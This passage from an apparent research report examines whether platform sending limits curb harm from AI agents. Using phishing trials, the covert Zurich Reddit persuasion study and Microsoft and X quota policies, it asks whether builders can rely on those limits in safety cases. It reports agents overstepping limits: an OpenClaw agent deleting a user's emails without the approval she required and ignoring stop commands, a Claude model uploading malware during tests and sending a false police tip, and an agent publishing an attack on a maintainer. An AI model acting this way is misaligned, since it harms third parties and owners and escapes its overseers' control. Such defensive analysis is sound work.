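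| Czybik and colleagues: generic, human | 1,918 emails | 4.1% | 21 |
| Czybik and colleagues: generic, AI | 1,735 emails | 3.7% | 19 |
| Czybik and colleagues: personalised, AI | 3,310 emails | 10.0% | 50 |
| Czybik and colleagues: personalised, human | 99 emails | 24.2% | 121 |

The 2008 pharmacy spam would have drawn 0.015 visits from 500 emails. Most of the gap between that and the German trial is not due to AI. Generic phishing in the trial got about 1,200 times as many clicks per email as Storm's spam, while AI personalisation multiplied clicks by a further 2.7. The trial's click rates were higher partly because the university had agreed to let the test emails past its spam filter, which would stop some of a real attacker's messages. But the university had also briefed its staff about phishing a week before the test, which probably lowered the click rates.

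The two trials reached different results on whether AI matches human experts, but they also made different comparisons. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the researcher in the German trial wrote a separate one for each person. Czybik and colleagues also used fairly small models that ran on their own computers, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

Human effort used to limit personalised phishing more tightly than any sending quota did. The researcher in the German trial spent seven minutes on each email, which allows about 68 in an eight-hour day. At a 24 percent click rate, these would produce 16 clicks. For an agent, the quota is the first limit it reaches. If it sends a full quota of 500 emails, it gets 50 clicks even at a 10 percent click rate.

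### From clicks to losses

Clicks in these trials led only to a survey or an explanation, so the click rates don't measure losses. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) gives some idea of how far the two can differ. It analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020, before today's language models. Employees clicked on 12.47 percent of the emails. In the tests that asked for login details, they gave them away in 2.99 percent of cases.

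The attacker's earnings are harder to estimate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker anything, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, with low, middle and high estimates of 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 percent. At those rates, the 50 clicks from 500 personalised AI emails in the German trial would give 0.3, 1.2 or 4 victims.

The loss per victim is even less certain. Heiding and colleagues assumed $136. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024, when about 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud, or about $33,000 each. That average covers every kind of online fraud, and people are probably more likely to report large losses. At the middle rate, 500 emails would cost their victims between about $160 and $39,000, whereas 500 pharmacy emails would have sold 0.4 cents' worth of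 pills.

On the middle estimate, one fraud succeeds for every 426 emails. To keep an account below one victim a month, a provider would have to cap it at 14 emails a day, about a third of the 40 assumed earlier for an office worker.

Someone trying to get into a company's systems may need only one employee's password. If each email has a 2.99 percent chance of producing one, and employees respond independently, the attacker has an even chance of success after 23 emails and a 95 percent chance after 100. No workable daily cap would prevent this. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the German trial's researchers work, recommends security measures designed on the assumption that some accounts will fall to personalised phishing. A sending quota only limits how many people an attacker can email, while these measures limit what the attacker can do with a stolen password.

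Reports from recipients may stop an attacker sooner than a cap would. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees reported 5.62 percent of the simulated emails, or about one in 18. Goodman and Rounthwaite's figure for ordinary spam is one in 1,000. But these employees had an official way to report suspicious emails at work, and an attacker's mail provider would learn of such reports only if the employer passed them on.

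### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Changing people's minds may take even fewer messages than defrauding them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes a covert study that a University of Zurich team ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them but didn't disclose that AI had written them. The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025.

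The team used 34 accounts. According to The Decoder, these posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. That is one delta for every 13 comments. PC Gamer reports that the researchers found the AI comments to be three to six times as persuasive as people's.

The result may not carry over to other places, because people come to this forum to have their views challenged and lose nothing by awarding a delta. A delta also doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a month later. But deltas leave out readers who changed their minds without saying so.

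The 34 accounts together averaged about 15 comments a day, or less than one per account every two days. Reddit doesn't appear to publish a general daily cap on comments, but even a cap of one per account per day would have allowed more than twice the team's average. On X, one unverified account could have posted all 1,783 replies in nine days.

Reddit's automated spam filters did better than a volume cap would have. The researchers said the filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, but the other 13 remained visible and the study ran for its full four months.

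The moderators learned of the study only afterwards, and called it unauthorised in an announcement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They objected mainly that nobody had asked users whether they wanted to take part. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the moderators called the study "psychological manipulation", and that the forum's rules ban bots and undisclosed AI. 404 Media reported that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told users the study was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands.

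The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits of studying persuasive AI outweighed the risks. People who know they are arguing with software may respond differently, so a covert trial measures something that an open one can't. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an archive of the same forum, without experimenting on its users. The researchers' defence also doesn't address the fact that the people who bore the risks had no chance to weigh them and consent.

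### An attack on a software maintainer

An agent can damage someone's reputation with one post. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

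The agent published the attack on its own website, where no social network's posting cap applied. A cap would not have helped even if it had applied, because one post was enough. Shambaugh worried less about the insult than about what would happen when someone who didn't know the background searched for his name and found the post.

The harm then spread through other people's mistakes, which a count of the agent's actions would not include. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, describes how the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he suspects that a chatbot invented the quotations when it couldn't read the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article.

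It is unclear how independently the agent acted. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, the forum for agents, clearly came from people. The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's follow-up (copied by Longterm Wiki), described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, which would make the attack a malfunction. But the operator kept the agent running for six days after the post and didn't explain why.

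The operator had given the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data, but these precautions did not protect Shambaugh. The agent kept posting about the dispute. A quota could have reduced the number of later posts, but shutting the agent down would have prevented them all.

### A false murder tip and a malware upload

Even the strictest workable quota would not have stopped the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. A website that collects tips on unsolved murders has to accept at least one tip from any stranger, because a witness may have only one to give.

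The harm was probably small, because the tip was marked as spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted days of detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. According to Fortune's October article, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". After this and similar incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access blocks even the first harmful action, which a quota can't do.

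A single action can also have many victims. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that a Claude model uploaded malware during a cybersecurity test, and that 15 systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. The agent made only one upload, and the harm spread through other people's computers, much as a false post can spread when users reshare it. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents in these tests to April and says it began reviewing the records on 23 July, so those incidents went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

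### Deleting the owner's email

Anti-spam quotas protect other people from an account. They may do little to protect the account's owner from an agent that is using it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent look through her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

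The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was too large for it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses older material when it runs out of room. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent lost the instruction to ask for approval during this compression and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

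The extent of the damage is a little unclear. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database says only that it attempted to delete them. Both entries are based on Yue's own account.

Google's sending limits would not have applied to these deletions. A cap on deletions could have helped, because losing 200 emails is worse than losing 20. It would need to count emails rather than commands, since one command may delete a whole folder. Bluesky counts deletions toward its limit, but an account can make 35,000 of them a day.

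Other safeguards would suit this case better than a daily cap. If the owner lets an agent read email but not delete it, the agent can still suggest what to remove, but it can't delete anything even if it forgets an instruction. If the mail service keeps deleted messages in a bin for a month, the owner can restore them.

### Which harms grow with volume

Dividing the number of actions by the number of harmful results gives a rough measure of how many actions an agent needs to cause one harmful result.

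| Result | Actions needed on average | Time at 500 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| One sale from the 2008 pharmacy spam | 12.4 million | 68 years |
| One infection from the 2008 postcard spam | 265,000 | 17 months |
| One fraud victim from personalised AI emails, on the middle estimate | 426 | 20 hours |
| One changed view in the Zurich experiment | 13 | 37 minutes |
| One published attack or false police tip | 1 | Immediate |

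An account that sends half as many spam, phishing or persuasive messages can expect half as many sales, victims or changed views. A quota therefore reduces these harms in proportion, but it works well only when one harmful result takes far more actions than the quota allows. It can make bulk spam from one account pointless, but a phishing account at the same limit could still defraud about one person a day. Deleting emails also does more damage the more an agent deletes, but platforms rarely cap deletions.

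The damage from a published attack, a false tip or a malware upload depends on what it contains and who acts on it. The general ceiling on harm gives no useful protection here, because nobody knows in advance the most harm one action could do.

The number of actions affects how often agents make serious mistakes. Suppose agents make one serious mistake in every 100,000 actions, and 10,000 agents each take 500 actions a day. Together they would make 50 serious mistakes a day. Cutting each agent's quota to 50 actions a day would reduce that to five, but each mistake could do as much damage as before.

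## Why platforms change their limits and sell exemptions

When a platform lowers a limit, it blocks more abuse but also more honest customers, and losing those customers directly costs it money. Abuse mostly harms outsiders, such as people who receive spam. Abuse costs the platform money only through complaints, blocked mail and a damaged reputation.

On purely financial grounds, lowering a limit pays only if

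platform's share of the harm × harm prevented > revenue lost.

Suppose a lower email cap would prevent $100,000 of harm a month, and the platform bears 10 percent of that harm. The lower cap would save the platform $10,000. If annoyed customers would take $30,000 of business elsewhere, the platform does better to keep the higher cap. But even if the lower cap also caused customers $20,000 of trouble, its total cost would be at most $50,000, half the harm it would prevent. The platform has even less reason to lower the cap if it earns money from the abuse, as Meta did from scam ads.

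Platforms also hear more from customers who can't send email than from strangers who get unwanted email. The customers complain to the company that sold them the mailbox, while the strangers usually just delete the message.

### Microsoft's cancelled mailbox limit

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would limit each mailbox in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, to 2,000 external recipients in any 24 hours. The existing limit of 10,000 recipients of any kind per mailbox still applies. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) gives the new limit's purpose as reducing "unfair usage and abuse of Exchange Online resources". Microsoft recommended a paid service to customers who needed to send more.

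Microsoft postponed the limit twice before cancelling it.

| Plan | Start for new organisations | Start for existing organisations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | January 2025 | July to December 2025 |
| Early 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| June 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| 6 January 2026 | Cancelled | Cancelled |

In November 2024, Microsoft also temporarily exempted US government organisations. It said the June 2025 delay was meant to reduce the impact on customers.

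Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) says customers had reported "significant operational challenges", made worse by the limited tools for sending bulk email. Microsoft still wanted to stop spam and to keep business software from sending bulk mail through ordinary mailboxes. It promised "smarter, more adaptive approaches" but gave no details.

Few mailboxes would have reached the limit, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), but some of those sent messages that businesses depended on. The paid alternative was also too complicated for most office staff, who were used to sending one Outlook email to a list.

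One reader commented that their employer sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies over five days each year, or about 7,600 a day. Under the new limit, a single mailbox would have needed 19 days, while four could have finished in five. Anyone with several mailboxes, including a spammer, could easily have got around the limit by splitting the work.

The cancelled limit would have helped more against a malfunctioning agent that uses only its owner's mailbox. If the owner takes three days to notice a fault, the agent can email up to 30,000 external recipients, compared with 6,000 under the limit. The limit would also have made an organisation's whole allowance harder to misuse. An organisation with 100 licences can email about 22,000 external recipients a day. An attacker can use all of that with three hijacked mailboxes, but would have needed 12 under the limit.

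### Why the organisation-wide limit went ahead

Microsoft did introduce its organisation-wide limit on external recipients, but more slowly than planned. In February 2025 it planned to apply the limit to every ordinary business customer from 31 March, but it didn't start enforcing it on the largest organisations until 22 April 2026.

Microsoft also used to count messages twice if a company routed them through an outside service to add a signature, but it now counts them once. Practical 365 reports that the double counting was meant to stop spammers from disguising their mail as coming from a company's own servers.

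Microsoft hasn't explained why it kept the organisation-wide limit and cancelled the mailbox limit. It may have done so because the organisation-wide limit still lets one mailbox send a lot of email. The employer with 38,000 renewal notices could send 7,600 a day even with a single licence, which allows 10,000. The number of complaints probably isn't the reason, since the announcement of the organisation-wide limit drew more comments (246) than the announcement of the mailbox limit (146).

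The organisation-wide limit also targets people who create an organisation just to send spam. Microsoft enforced it first on trial organisations and those with one licence. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a further limit of 100 external messages a day for organisations that send from the free domain Microsoft gives them. An honest business can avoid this limit by using its own domain. The autumn 2026 cuts applied to new organisations, trials and free education licences.

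X has also restricted free users more than paying ones. In August 2025 it removed likes and follows from the free version of its API to fight manipulation, but left them in the paid versions, according to its developer changelog. Starting with the free version is sensible because spammers probably prefer free accounts, but it is also where a platform has the least revenue to lose.

### Buying a higher limit from Microsoft

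Microsoft sells two services for bulk email. High Volume Email sends only internal messages, such as payroll notices to staff. *High Volume Email Is Now Available in Exchange Online* (Carlson, 2026) announced its full launch on 31 March. Customers need Azure Communication Services to send bulk email outside their organisation.

| | High Volume Email | Azure Communication Services |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the email | People inside the organisation | Anyone |
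| Price | $42 per million recipients | About $274 per million messages |
| Counts towards the organisation's external limit | No | No |

The Azure price, from Office 365 for IT Pros' *High Volume Email is Generally Available and Ready to Charge* (2026), is for small messages, and larger ones cost more.

Microsoft says in an undated guide that the Azure service can handle up to two million emails an hour. One ordinary mailbox would need 200 days to send that many. The guide lists "Overcoming external email limits" among the service's features. Microsoft therefore limits ordinary mailboxes and also sells a way around the limit, which gives it a financial reason to prefer a paid exemption to a higher free limit. This doesn't prove that Microsoft set the limits to sell the service, since bulk mail can disrupt a system built for office correspondence.

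In *New Limit on M365 Mail Starts May 2025*, Rob Helm (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, advised customers to expect more limits and more ways to pay for exemptions. Microsoft has since added the limit on free domains and started charging for High Volume Email, although it dropped the mailbox limit.

Azure customers start with a default limit on how much email they can send and must apply to raise it. Microsoft asks for the company's name and website, how much email it wants to send, where it got the addresses and how it handles people who unsubscribe. The customer must send from its own domain and keep its rate of failed emails below 2 percent. Microsoft also considers spam reports, and approval isn't automatic.

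The failure rule would have excluded the AI Village agents that invented most of their addresses, but the form doesn't ask whether an AI agent will write or send the emails. An agent with a good delivery record could therefore get a higher limit without anyone at Microsoft considering what might happen if it malfunctioned.

Microsoft can still block a paying customer. In January 2026, DesLauriers (2026) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after the Azure service blocked his organisation because of its sender reputation. He had found a pattern of bounced emails and removed the bad addresses from his list. Another customer, commenting on Microsoft's cancellation notice, alleged that spammers were using the same service for phishing and that Microsoft wasn't stopping them. Neither account shows how reliably Microsoft catches abuse.

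### Buying access to X

X forbids customers on its cheaper API plans from sending automated replies to people who haven't invited them, but it lets Enterprise customers do so. When the rule took effect, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called it part of "Operation Kill the bots", according to Cubbins.

The exemption helps a company answer customers who complain without mentioning the company, but an unwanted automated reply is no less bothersome when the sender has paid more. The rule protects people from small operators and lets X decide which large operators may contact them.

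X has also made it cheaper to try out a small bot through its API and more expensive to spread links in bulk. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X used to charge a flat $200 or $5,000 and now charges by usage. An account that makes 50 posts a day pays about $22.50 a month, or $300 if every post contains a link. Most commercial users still need the Enterprise plan.

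X charges one cent for a reply someone has invited and 1.5 cents for an ordinary post, which slightly favours contact that people want. But it also returns up to 20 percent of what customers spend on the API as credit for Grok, its AI model. Customers can use that credit to generate more text to post.

Other companies resell some Enterprise features. Vista Social, which makes software for managing social media accounts, joined X's Enterprise offering and began charging $29 a month per X profile in March 2026. It advertises automated direct messages among the new features. If resellers also passed on the exemption from the reply rule, a small operator could get it without an Enterprise contract. X would then depend partly on the reseller to check customers and cut off those who abused the exemption.

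### What payment deters

A price deters abuse when each action earns less than it costs. At $274 per million messages, Microsoft would have charged about $95,000 to send the 348 million pharmacy emails that researchers tracked in 2008. Those emails led to attempted purchases of about $2,700, so the campaign would have lost more than $90,000.

Azure's price for sending email is too low to deter personalised fraud. The middle estimate from the phishing trials is one successful fraud for every 426 emails. Sending that many through Azure would cost about 12 cents, and the researchers assumed a loss of $136 per victim. The price would have to be more than 1,000 times as high to stop this fraud, and few honest businesses would pay that.

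Paying also creates a record of who is responsible. Microsoft bills for High Volume Email through a credit card attached to an Azure account, and its application for a higher Azure limit asks about the business. A company that depends on its account has a good reason to protect it. The record is much less useful if the payer uses a stolen card or a shell company. A well-funded operator can also register a real business and meet every requirement.

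Payment does little to stop a malfunctioning agent, because the agent is spending its owner's money. If a loop sends 10,000 emails through Azure, the owner's bill rises by $2.74. An agent could use High Volume Email to send everyone in a company of 1,000 people 1,000 messages each for $42. Customers can set a budget for High Volume Email and get an alert as spending approaches it, but charges this small could easily go unnoticed.

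Charging for exemptions therefore works best against cheap bulk spam. It does little to prevent profitable fraud or serious mistakes, and each exemption raises the maximum number of people an agent can reach. A platform could reduce this risk by approving a specific use, such as appointment reminders to existing patients, instead of a higher limit for any purpose.

### Can an agent's builder rely on these limits?

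A company that builds an AI agent may want to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe enough for a particular use. The company might cite a platform's limit as evidence that the agent can email only so many people a day.

The best reason to include the limit is that the platform enforces it outside the agent, which makes it more independent of the agent's faults than most safeguards inside the agent. The platform still counts the agent's messages if the agent misreads its instructions, a hidden command manipulates it, or the builder's own software fails.

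But the builder doesn't control the limit. A company that planned in 2025 around Microsoft's mailbox limit would have expected each mailbox to reach at most 2,000 external recipients a day. After Microsoft cancelled the limit, the real maximum was five times as high. The agent's safety case would then have been wrong even if the agent hadn't changed.

Even a platform's own documents can be wrong about which limits are in force. Microsoft's guide to Azure says that Exchange Online limits customers to 2,000 external recipients a day, although that limit never took effect. While Microsoft was rolling out the organisation-wide limit, its report for administrators could show recipients as blocked when enforcement was off and the emails were still going out. A builder should check that a limit is in force, preferably by testing it with addresses they control.

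Platforms can change their limits with little notice. Tony Redmond complained in Practical 365 that Microsoft announced the organisation-wide limit about a week before the planned rollout, without listing it on its public roadmap or notifying administrators in their usual control panel. X removed likes and follows from its free API on the day it announced the change. Stricter limits like these can stop a legitimate agent halfway through its work, though they don't increase the number of people it can reach. Builders need to plan for such interruptions too, particularly if people depend on the agent's messages.

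Some limits are secret or depend on the platform's judgement. Microsoft says it may restrict organisations further for suspicious sending, spam or late payment, but gives no figures. These restrictions may stop a faulty agent early, but the builder can't tell when they will apply, so the safety case shouldn't depend on them.

The same agent can also have different limits with different customers. From late 2026, a trial organisation can email 500 external recipients a day, while an established one with 10,000 licences can email about 325,000. A new customer's limit rises automatically as its account gets older. A builder that sells one agent to all these customers has to base the safety case on the highest limit any of them has, or set a lower limit itself.

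Microsoft also doesn't commit in its announcements to keeping a limit for the sake of people outside its service. Its notice cancelling the mailbox limit explains the difficulties for senders but doesn't estimate how many more unwanted emails other people might receive. When a builder relies on a platform's limit to protect strangers, those strangers have little say in whether the platform keeps it.

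Platform limits are more useful as a backup to the builder's own cap. Suppose a builder allows an agent 100 external recipients a day and enforces this on a server the agent can't change. Suppose also that this cap fails on one day in 100, and that the agent then sends as much as Microsoft allows. With Microsoft's mailbox limit of 10,000, the average is at most

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199 recipients a day.

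Under the cancelled limit of 2,000, it would have been 119. With the builder's own cap, Microsoft's decision has much less effect on the average, but the worst day is still five times worse.

This calculation assumes that the agent can send email only through the mailbox. If it also has access to the company's Azure account, it may be able to send through the paid service, and those emails would not count toward the builder's cap or the mailbox limit. The builder has to block that route separately by giving the agent permission to use only the mailbox.
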